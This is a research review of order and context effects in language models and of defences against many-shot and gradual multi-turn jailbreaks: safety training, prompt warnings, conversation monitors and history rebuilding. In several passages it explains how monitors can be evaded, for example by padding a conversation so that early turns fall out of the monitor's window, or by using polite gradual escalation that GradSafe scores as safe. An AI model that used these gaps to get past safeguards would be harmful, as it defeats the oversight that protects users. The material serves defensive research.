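Similar problems arise when a model judges several items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked three OpenAI models to rate two business models, then swapped their order. The ratings of GPT-4o and o4-mini changed more visibly than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the more capable models were not more stable in this test. That ranking is uncertain because each condition had only 20 ratings. Scores on many criteria also changed depending on whether the models were asked for judgments separately or jointly.

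That experiment did not test whether a good or bad document affects the relevance score of the next one. Temkit's histories of approvals and rejections come closer to testing this. They probably made models more lenient, whether the history contained mostly approvals or mostly rejections.

In price negotiations, models respond to an opening offer much as people do. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models playing sellers to use anchoring and found that it influenced the outcome. Reasoning models were less susceptible, and the personality assigned to a model made no significant difference. Some movement towards an opening offer is reasonable, as it is with any plausible hint.

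The first conditions in a game can also have a lasting effect on a model's decisions. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) had models decide how much stock to order over many rounds, starting with either high or low profit margins. After the margins changed, the models' adjustments still depended on which margin had come first. The effect appeared in several models, but its size depended on how customer demand varied.

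### Evidence and verdicts

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), Cheng, Shen and colleagues ran the test most similar to the jury experiments. They split historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. Six models received the evidence over three rounds and gave a verdict in each. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one version and last in the other.

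Cheng and colleagues report that language models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first. They call this primacy and compare it to people discounting later evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Jury research predicts recency, where later evidence has more influence, when people give a verdict after each item, so if the result is primacy, the models did not match people.

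The evidence for that reading is weak. The conviction rates in Cheng and colleagues' main table come from the first round, when the two versions of the court had seen different evidence. When told to follow Bayes' rule, for example, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases in one version and 21.9% in the other. Any sensible juror would also produce a large gap at that stage. Only the last round, when both versions have seen everything, can isolate the effect of order, and Cheng and colleagues plot those results but don't tabulate them. They also say that convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed, whereas a court that discounted later evidence would have changed its verdict very little.

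*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used a cleaner design, placing the same piece of evidence at one of four positions in a ten-item list and filling the other places with neutral text. Of seven model versions, four gave the evidence more weight when it came first, two, including Claude Opus 5, gave it more weight when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear difference. Ibis0 favoured early evidence when it answered directly and later evidence when it wrote out its reasoning, but Qwen3 favoured early evidence either way.

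In its basic form, the belief-adjustment model doesn't predict these effects. Neutral text has a strength of zero, so adding it before or after the evidence should leave the final belief unchanged. Losing sensitivity over a long list could produce primacy, but not the recency seen in Claude Opus 5.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) also found that models could reach different final beliefs when given the same data in different orders, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reached the same result every time. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) offers a way to measure such differences in people and models, using one parameter that gives extra weight to either older or newer evidence. It cites Hogarth and Einhorn, but it weights evidence by age, whereas in their belief-adjustment model the effect of each item depends on the current belief. No known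 study directly tests the belief-adjustment model on language models.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were the same in both versions. Wu likens this to human jurors who make up their minds early, but the two verdicts came from separate prompts, so the model had no earlier verdict to stick to when it read the statement. The statement may instead have added little to the evidence. Wu did not vary the order of the evidence, and none of these studies measured whether a model interprets an ambiguous fact in favour of the side it already leans towards.

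### How the predictions did

The table covers ordinary judgment only. Some rows rely on experiments from earlier sections.

| Prediction | What models did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Surveys** | | |
| Options in one message favour the first; options spread over turns favour the last | Rupprecht and colleagues found that models favoured the last option in a prompt | First part failed; second not tested |
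| Response-order effects shrink in more capable models, but question-order effects do not | Larger models generally coped better with changed prompts; question-order results varied without a clear link to capability | First part mostly held; second not properly tested |
| With two rivals, coming second helps the less popular and hurts the more popular | One of Kang's pairs showed this pattern, but repetition could explain it | Not settled |
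| A general answer moves towards one specific answer, or away from it if the questions seem to be a pair | No matching experiment | Not tested |
| One related question matters more than many unrelated ones | One earlier question moved Qwen3-4B's answers by about 24 points; Temkit's fifty trivia questions had a smaller effect on two other models | Held, on indirect evidence |
| **Juries** | | |
| Verdicts after every fact show recency | Cheng and colleagues report primacy, on weak evidence | Not settled |
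| One verdict at the end of a complex case shows recency | In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, five models favoured the second party, three the first and the rest neither | Failed as a general rule |
| One judgment of a short, simple list shows primacy | Hämäläinen's three models showed recency when they rated candidates separately | Failed |
| Order has no effect when all the facts agree, and its effect grows with the strength of conflicting facts | No matching experiment | Not tested |
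| Recency weakens as the list of facts grows | No matching experiment | Not tested |
| Scrambling one side's story costs it votes | Models convicted more often when evidence formed a causal story, but only under instructions to judge that way | Not tested without instructions |
| Jurors read ambiguous facts in favour of the side they prefer | No matching experiment | Not tested |
| An irrelevant number pulls an estimate, and an opposite number only partly reverses the pull | Many models moved towards a number; GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards a random one | First part held for many models; second not tested |

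Human research has therefore been better at suggesting what to test than at predicting whether a model will favour the start or the end of a text. Even if these predictions were all correct, that would not show that the research can predict jailbreaks. Unlike a survey answer, a jailbreak has to overcome safety training, and the attacker can rewrite a message after seeing the reply.

The two predictions about refusals have even less support. None of these studies tested the first, that a model that helps one side of a dispute will become more willing to give the other side the same help. The second was that a friendly message helps an attacker more after an alarming request than before one. Jordan's experiment with a large request followed by a smaller one is only loosely related to the second prediction, and it moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions.

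Compliance also did not build up over time in a study of role-played conversations. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave models roles such as a school principal and a teacher, and had one ask the other for something unsafe. As with people, requests from the higher-ranking role were more likely to succeed. But compliance fell slightly between the fifth and fifteenth turns in all three models measured over time. For requests from the higher-ranking role, compliance fell from 9.0% to 8.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 11.5% to 10.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 7.6% to 7.1% in GPT-5.

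These changes are too small to show that long conversations make models safer. The requests also did not escalate as they do in Crescendo, so the result is not evidence that such attacks fail.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

When a model behaves like a person, the cause may be different. Models learn from text written by people with these biases, and some of that text describes the classic experiments, so a model could reproduce an effect by imitation. Kang checked for memorised survey results by changing the names in three pairs of questions. The size of the order effect changed substantially for only one pair, but three pairs are too few to rule out memorisation.

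Fatigue and fading memory, which are used to explain some order effects in people, are unlikely causes in language models, because a model does not tire and usually receives the whole history again for each reply. A model may still make poor use of early text, which can look like forgetting, but a reminder or a rest would not address the same cause in a model as in a person.

Primacy can appear even when a network has no human text to imitate. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) trained networks on an artificial memory task and found that they favoured early items. This finding, together with the results for the left-to-right network in *Lost in the Middle*, suggests that the way a network processes a sequence can be enough to produce primacy.

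Models may also overdo the human tendency to adopt a conversation partner's style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues and compared the models' replies with the original human ones. In 79.2% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the person had. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than those without that training. Blevins and colleagues suspect that people and models adapt through very different mechanisms.

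A shared cause is more plausible for order effects that come from the rules of conversation. Human dialogue contains many examples of people avoiding repetition and treating related questions as a pair, so a model could learn those expectations from text and apply them much as people do. The experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai would be a good test because it includes a prediction of when the effect should reverse. If a model reproduced that reversal, it would be much better evidence than matching the direction of a single effect, which a model has a fair chance of doing by accident.

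The conditions that change primacy in models can differ from those in humans. Fitch found that Gemma 4-e4b favoured the first of two conflicting notes more strongly when their wording was identical except for the answer. In a direct comparison, describing a note as an official guideline or a recent update mattered about four times as much as its position. Satisficing theory does not obviously explain why identical wording would strengthen primacy, so knowing how tired survey respondents behave would be little help in predicting this model's behaviour.

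## Training, warnings and monitoring as defences

Developers can defend a model without changing the conversation history by training it to resist an attack, adding a warning to the prompt, or running a second program that monitors the conversation. They have to test each defence on the models, because research on people is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

### What training changes

In the power law for many-shot attacks, C sets how unlikely a harmful answer is when the prompt contains few or no examples, and α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. Anil and colleagues tracked both through Claude 2.0's safety training, which included supervised learning (training on good replies) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good replies). Training raised C, so harmful answers to prompts with few or no examples became less likely. It did not lower α, so each further example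 helped the attacker as much as before.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. If K is 0, the number of examples an attacker needs to bring the law down to a value *v* is

*n* = (C / *v*)^(1/α)

As before, a value of 1 means a probability of 37%, and 0.25 means 78%.

| | Examples needed for a value of 1 | Examples needed for a value of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (C = 4, α = 0.5) | 16 | 256 |
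| C doubled to 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 256 | 65,536 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, while halving α squares it. At about 340 tokens each, the 1,024 examples needed after doubling C would fit easily in a million-token context window. The 65,536 needed after halving α would take about 22 million tokens, more than twice the largest window that Anil and colleagues mention.

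They acknowledge that a higher C may be enough to protect a model with a short window. But they found that adding a second kind of jailbreak to the examples could lower C again, and in this case halving C would cancel the benefit of doubling it.

Training aimed at the attack did no better. Anil and colleagues trained a model to give harmless replies after attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The training raised C but hardly changed α. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 had the same result. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting fix has to lower α or raise K, the law's lower limit.

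### A flatter slope in one small model

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope in Llama 3.1 8B by combining training with the removal of role markers. The company running the model deletes any special tokens that a user types, so an attacker has to invent other labels for the fake turns.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented ones, and every attack ended with the assistant behaving properly. The set also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

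They then attacked the model with as many examples as would reliably fit, which was 28 for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Type of attack | No defence | Markers removed | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
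| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The training attacks came only from the insults and the first set of harmful questions, so the defence also worked on questions from other sources. Removing markers is useful in fewer cases, because it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download or a service that lets programmers write assistant turns directly, as Anthropic's does.

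Ackerman and Panickssery call the combination of training and removing markers the most effective defence. In their figures, training alone stopped further examples from helping the attacker on three of the four sets. Removing markers as well mainly lowered the initial likelihood of harmful answers. On the first set of harmful questions, further examples still helped the attacker even with both defences. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

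They could not test this estimate because they worked within 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit. Kim and colleagues gave the same model far longer prompts, so someone could now test the estimate.

The short window may also help explain why the two teams disagree. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and never tested longer ones, whereas Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in their targeted training. Ackerman and Panickssery themselves credit the invented markers in their training set and report that the model did not generalise beyond the training data without them. They also suspect that a model this small resists some attacks only because it can't make sense of unfamiliar labels.

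Training a model to resist examples could make it refuse too much or stop learning from examples. To check for the first problem, Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that looked harmful. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and still refused the harmful ones.

For the second, they gave the model up to 64 examples of labelling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, with no instructions. It did as well as before. This was a fairly easy check, since the training set included number puzzles specifically to protect this ability.

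Ackerman and Panickssery's one unfavourable result came from ordinary conversations. On a standard test of chat quality, the trained model scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference that could be due to chance. But when two judge models compared replies side by side in long, harmless conversations, they chose the original model's reply in 52% to 59% of cases and the trained model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attributed this to style, because the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Neither model gave an inappropriate reply in these conversations.

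### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this against attacks with 205 examples. In one, they put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal from Claude 2.0, before the attack. The success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. In the other, they put a warning before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final question, and the rate fell to 2%. (They describe these as results for requests involving deception, but their appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The 61% fits that better, since it is close to the average for the four categories without a defence.)

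The two defences differ in both content and placement, so either difference could explain the gap. The refusals are examples, and the attacker's examples outnumber them ten to one. If the model follows the most common pattern, 20 refusals should make little difference wherever they appear. The warning told the model that the question might be a trick, that it should think before answering and that it was free to refuse. Because the warning is an instruction, adding more examples does not outnumber it in the same way.

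Placement could matter just as much. The refusals were nearly 70,000 tokens away from the final question, while the reminder came immediately after it. Late refusals worked well against Li and colleagues' role-play attack, so the refusals here might have worked better at the end of the many-shot prompt.

However, a warning apparently doesn't have to come last to be useful. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model), Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its chat app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A system prompt normally comes before everything else. The comparison is not direct, because Opus 5 is a much newer model and Anthropic did not limit these tests to many-shot attacks.

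Anil and colleagues did not test placement separately from content. Such a test would need six versions of the prompt, with either refusals or warnings of equal length placed before the attack, after it or in both places. Content would be the better explanation if a warning before the attack worked nearly as well as warnings in both places, whereas a large improvement from moving refusals after the attack would point to placement.

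The 2% figure also does not reflect how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests. Anil and colleagues did not measure this, and they recommend testing it before anyone relies on the warning. They also did not test attackers who knew about the warning and wrote their examples to counter it.

### Monitors that judge the whole conversation

A monitor is a separate program that reads a conversation and flags it if it looks like an attack. Gradual escalation is hard to spot when a monitor judges each message on its own, so newer monitors read several turns together.

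Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a multi-turn jailbreak detector built at the security company Zscaler. It first turns each message into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words in any turn. They trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 42% were attacks.

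| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' monitor | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| The same monitor with a plain average of the turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The plain average missed many more attacks, presumably because many harmless turns diluted the few suspicious ones. The comparison with Claude is less fair, because Hu and colleagues trained their monitor on the same broad types of attack as in the test.

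A false-alarm rate of 2.8% also means that most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, then in a million conversations the monitor would catch 921 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 28,000 harmless conversations, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but not if it ends the conversation.

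The monitor keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each. An attacker could push the early turns out of this window by sending harmless messages, and the monitor would process very little of a many-shot attack sent as one long message. Hu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests whether seeing more of the conversation helps a monitor detect attacks. Its monitor, JDPI, scored each user message either alone or together with all the earlier ones. With the earlier messages, false alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0% and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 82 harmless conversations and 142 attacks, so the history prevented 24 false alarms but caught only three more attacks, and those three could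 be due to chance.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested a monitor called GradSafe and found that more conversation history had the opposite effect. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then compares the direction of this change with the direction typical of harmful requests.

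The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, with attacks written by people and real conversations for comparison, AUC was 0.81 when GradSafe scored one message at a time and 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal. But on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring everything together worked best, with an AUC of only 0.59.

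A monitor may benefit from conversation history only if it can pick out the turns that matter. Hu and colleagues' comparison with a plain average supports this, but the Qwen result doesn't fit it well.

The choice of harmless conversations made an even larger difference. GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98 when it read three messages at a time and was tested against 183 model-written conversations on subjects such as cooking and travel. Its AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations. The alarm threshold that had worked best on the model-written conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the harmless conversations used in the test resemble what people write.

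GradSafe also failed on gradual escalation. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, its AUC was 0.50 with one message at a time, which is no better than chance. With three messages, the AUC was 0.31, meaning it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. Crescendo's messages are polite and formal, and the harmful text appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't check. A monitor that checks the replies might catch these attacks, but only after the model has written something harmful.

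Another approach looks for change. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures how far a model's internal state has moved since the conversation began:

drift = (*h*ₜ − *h*₀) · *u*

Here *h*₀ is the state at the start, *h*ₜ is the state at turn *t*, and *u* is a direction that serves as the warning signal. The measure detected almost every harmful task that an attacker had split into acceptable-looking steps. It does not suit requests that are openly harmful from the first message, because there is no later shift to detect. A developer would need another defence against those, such as the model's own refusals.

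*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor whose performance did not decline in the longest conversations tested, but that group included anything with five or more turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a set of monitors whose developers deliberately left long contexts out of the training data because including them would have required much more computing. They did test the monitors on long contexts and on harmless conversations about cybersecurity that resembled gradual attacks.

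### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The company did not report how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

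Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The company also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further training to recognise risks that emerge gradually. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, but it can't start from 95%, so these tests must have been harder than the earlier ones or measured something different.

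All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests and mostly concern people in distress, who are not trying to defeat the safeguards. Training that helps a model detect growing despair may not work against attackers who work gradually.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe little overall change in multi-turn safety from one model to the next. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted when users asked how to make a risky activity less harmful.

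Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Single-message tests therefore don't reliably show how a model's multi-turn safety has changed. Comparisons with an earlier model also can't show whether safeguards weaken within a conversation. To measure that, a developer would have to make the same harmful requests at turn 4 and turn 40 and publish both refusal rates.

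## Changing the history as a defence

Developers can also defend a model through context management, which means choosing, shortening or rebuilding the conversation history that the application sends with each message. Most research on context management aims for better or cheaper answers, and only a few experiments involve an attacker.

### Repeating what the user said

The smallest change to the history is to add text. Laban and Hayashi's closing message, which restated every piece of the task, recovered 52% of GPT-4o's loss and 44% of GPT-4o-mini's. An application couldn't copy this, because it can't identify the user's last message in advance. Laban and Hayashi therefore tried repeating all the earlier pieces in every new user message. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.1% to 65.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4% to 61.8%, although both had scored above 85% with the full instruction. They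 describe this as recovering 15% to 20% of the loss, which fits GPT-4o, but their figures for GPT-4o-mini give 31%.

Both versions leave the model's wrong answers in the history, and correcting a model seems hard while its errors are still there. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested 14 pairings of model and data set after a user had pressed a false claim. When the user withdrew the claim, only 2 of the 14 returned to normal, and asking the model to check the facts worked in 3. Deleting the affected turns from the history worked in all 14, and replacing them with a neutral summary worked in 11. But deletion had an unfair advantage, because the experimenters knew which turns to delete.

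### Shortening the history

Huang and colleagues tried heavier cuts on real conversations from two public chat-log collections. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the same user messages with the full history and with four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared the answers on quality and on whether they stayed on topic.

| What the model received | Result compared with the full history |
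|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| The current message and the exchange just before it | Often as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, about equally on topic |
| The current message only | Much worse |

The summaries and the single exchange used about one-eighth as much context as the full history. Summaries may have worked so well because models given their old replies in full tended to repeat them. With summaries, the typical answer was about 25% shorter.

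People also use one chat for several unrelated questions. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user messages could be answered without any history, so shortening the history does no harm for those messages. It would probably do more harm to someone who spends fifty turns on one contract or program.

The result for dropped replies depends partly on the judge. When GPT-5 judged with only the user's messages as context, dropping the replies often did about as well as keeping them. Huang and colleagues also trained a program to decide at each turn whether the model needed its old replies. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance but used 87% of the tokens, so it saved far fewer tokens than dropping every reply.

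To estimate how often old replies do harm, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers in 150 conversations. It found context pollution in 104 answers (14.3%) and in 59 of the conversations (39.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier reply when the user had asked for something different. These figures depend on one model's judgment, and the researchers checked only some of the cases by hand.

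They then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because pollution by definition carries something over from an earlier reply, and the unrelated text had nothing relevant to carry over. Some cases would also have disappeared by chance in a second run with the original replies. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", so it had apparently treated the filler as its own work.

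### When dropping the replies works

Laban and Hayashi's split tasks suit this method because the user's messages together contain the whole task. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested it on hard questions from four of those tasks. Dropping the model's replies raised GPT-5.4's average score from 60.4% to 74.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 51.3% to 69.5% and Kimi-K2.6's from 60.4% to 68.2%. The user's words stayed the same, so the old replies must have caused some of the errors. That fits both the anchoring view and the view that models misread the user's intent.

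The method fails when later turns depend on earlier replies. A user who writes "sharpen sentence 2" is referring to a draft that only the model's reply contains. In a test with 19 customer-service tasks, three models had to fix a caller's phone problem by running diagnostic tools. They completed 68% to 79% of the tasks with the full history, but none in 170 scored runs without their own turns. Only those turns contained the diagnostic results, so the models repeated the same checks until they reached the step limit.

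A developer could store tool results separately and drop only the model's commentary, but the main comparison did not include that version. Coding agents usually summarise the history instead. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarising is the default in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Summaries also lose a lot of information. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed, replaced the history partway through with a summary, and had a model continue. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, finished 68.5% of them, and the average was 56.7%. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once won't succeed every time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods on four leading models, and none consistently beat letting the model summarise its own work.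 Even saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult gave no consistent advantage.

The timing of a summary matters as well. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that most agents summarise when the context window is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what the history contains. An agent that waits until the window is nearly full may by then have been working from its own mistakes for a long time.

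### Rebuilding the conversation with AC3

The researchers who ran the customer-service test also propose a method, AC3, that is meant to remove bad replies without losing the useful work in them. Before the main model answers, a second model, the analyser, takes these steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages and the developer's instructions, and writes one complete description of the task.
2. It compares that description with the whole conversation, and lists what the earlier replies got right and where they went wrong.
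3. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the task description, the work it judged correct and the user's latest message.

In the snowball problem, the description would include the melting from the start. The analyser would mark the old answer of three hours as wrong, and the main model would get the whole problem without that answer. The standard version of AC3 usually leaves the first two user turns alone and rebuilds a conversation at most three times.

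The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on the split tasks. The last column gives AC3's gain over the full history as a share of the gain from dropping the replies.

| Task | Full history | Replies dropped | AC3 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Code | 15.8% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 84% |
| Commands for other software | 34.8% | 82.6% | 61.3% | 55% |
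| Database queries | 4.0% | 32.0% | 38.7% | More than all of it |

These gains look larger than they would in ordinary use because, for each task, the researchers had picked up to 25 questions that the model failed most often with the full history. Accuracy on questions picked this way tends to rise on a retest even if nothing else changes. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-mini on the complete sets, using AC3 without its usual limits. Accuracy on all 100 coding questions rose from 83% to 92%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 49 on the selected questions. On all 107 database questions, it rose from 56.1% to 75.7%, higher than the 69.2% from dropping the replies.

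Another problem with the maths result is that the analyser may have solved the questions itself. In a related test with three other models, 47% of its notes on maths questions already contained the answer, and AC3 gave no gain on the rest. The notes hardly ever contained the answer for code and database queries, where the gains remained.

AC3 uses two or three extra model calls each time it analyses a turn, so the extra computation could explain some of its success. The researchers tested this by having a model condense the history faithfully, without looking for errors. On the full database set, this scored 53.3% with one call per turn and 47.7% with two, no better than leaving the history unchanged. Across 340 summaries, the condensing model never pointed out a mistake in an earlier reply.

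That seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' good results for summaries. But a single sentence has little room for a wrong assumption or a faulty line of code, whereas a faithful summary is supposed to keep them. The tests also differed, since Huang and colleagues asked which answer a judge preferred in ordinary chats, while the split tasks have right and wrong answers.

AC3 is also much less precise than its second step suggests. The researchers inserted one false and one true statement into earlier replies. The rebuilding removed the false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but it also removed most of the true ones. Only 5 of 66 passages from the models' own replies remained. The researchers conclude that AC3 works because it rebuilds the task from the user's messages, not because it picks out the good parts of the replies.

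This helps explain AC3's weaker results elsewhere. On the customer-service tasks, it scored 7 to 12 points below the full history, though the difference could be due to chance. In real conversations, GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, preferred AC3's answers to those from the full history about 84% of the time, but the preference depended on the judge. In one check, three other judges preferred the answers that models gave with their own earlier replies removed.

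### An auditor that sees too much

The most useful finding for other applications came from a version of AC3 that gave the analyser the model's replies while it wrote the task description. This version added the analysis to the conversation and kept the old replies in place.

| Task | Description written without the replies | Description written with the replies | No analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80% | 40% | 60% |
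| Code | 53% | 11% | 16% |
| Database queries | 32% | 8% | 4% |

On maths and code, using a reviewer misled by the old replies gave worse results than using no reviewer. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requests did not fix this, so the researchers keep the replies out of its input. Each figure comes from a single run on about 20 questions, and the 20-point drop below the baseline in maths amounts to only four problems, but all three tasks show a large loss.

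The result fits Kapetanovic and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many wrong labels when it could see them as when it couldn't. Both results suggest that a model judge should start in a fresh context, with the text and the criteria but no earlier scores or verdicts. If a developer wants a second opinion, the second judge shouldn't see the first one's reasoning.

This advice doesn't suit every judge. A monitor that looks for gradual attacks still needs to see the earlier turns, but not the earlier verdicts on whether those turns were safe.

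### Repairing one mistake or starting again

Between keeping everything and starting again, a developer can try to find the one misunderstanding that caused a failure. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose a method called Loci for assistants that record what they learn about a user's goal at each turn. When the user rejects a suggestion, Loci gives every recorded interpretation a score:

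score = total probability of the possible goals that the interpretation rules out

Suppose an assistant has noted that a customer wants to fly before 6 p.m. and wants a direct flight. The customer rejects the assistant's suggestion, and the three remaining flights have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first two leave after 6 p.m., the note about the time scores 0.9 (0.6 + 0.3). If only the third has a stopover, the note about direct flights scores 0.1. Loci deletes a note with a high score, asks the customer about one with a middling score and keeps the rest.

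In free-form conversations, this method reduced the number of extra turns needed after a failure by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested. It requires a list of possible goals, which is available for a flight search but usually not for an open-ended chat.

Starting a new conversation is the most drastic option. Laban and Hayashi recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start afresh. GPT-4o scored much higher when it received all the pieces in one new message, which supports starting afresh. However, the AC3 findings suggest that users would do better to copy out their own messages, because a model that writes the consolidation with its wrong answers still in the conversation may include some assumptions from those answers.

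A fresh start also loses useful history. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile app that has a small model write puzzles and opens a new session after every five. Each new session has no record of which puzzles the app has rejected, but the developers found that in larger batches, quality improved enough to make up for this.

### When the user is an attacker

A more accurate model is not necessarily harder to attack. What matters for security is which parts of an attack remain after each change.

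| Change | The attacker's earlier messages | The model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the user's messages | Kept and repeated | Kept |
| Summarising the replies | Kept | Shortened |
| Keeping the last exchange | Only the latest kept | Only the latest kept |
| Dropping the replies | Kept | Removed |
| Rebuilding with AC3 | Merged into a task description | Only restated work that the analyser approved |
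| Starting afresh | Removed | Removed |

Removing the assistant's replies from the history should weaken a many-shot attack that relies on invented assistant turns, because it removes the examples of compliance. The attacker's questions would remain, though. Huang and colleagues replace each reply with "[Response provided]", and a hundred harmful questions each followed by those words could still suggest an assistant that answers everything. Examples packed into one long user message would also remain, because only the assistant's replies are removed.

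The effect on gradual escalation is harder to predict. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, compliance fell sharply when the last message named the word instead of referring back to it, so a rebuilt conversation that states the whole request plainly might make a model refuse. But AC3 takes the task from the user's messages alone, and Crescendo's messages are polite enough that the resulting task description could look innocent. AC3 also treats the user's messages as the truth about the task, which is sensible with customers but becomes risky when the user is an attacker.

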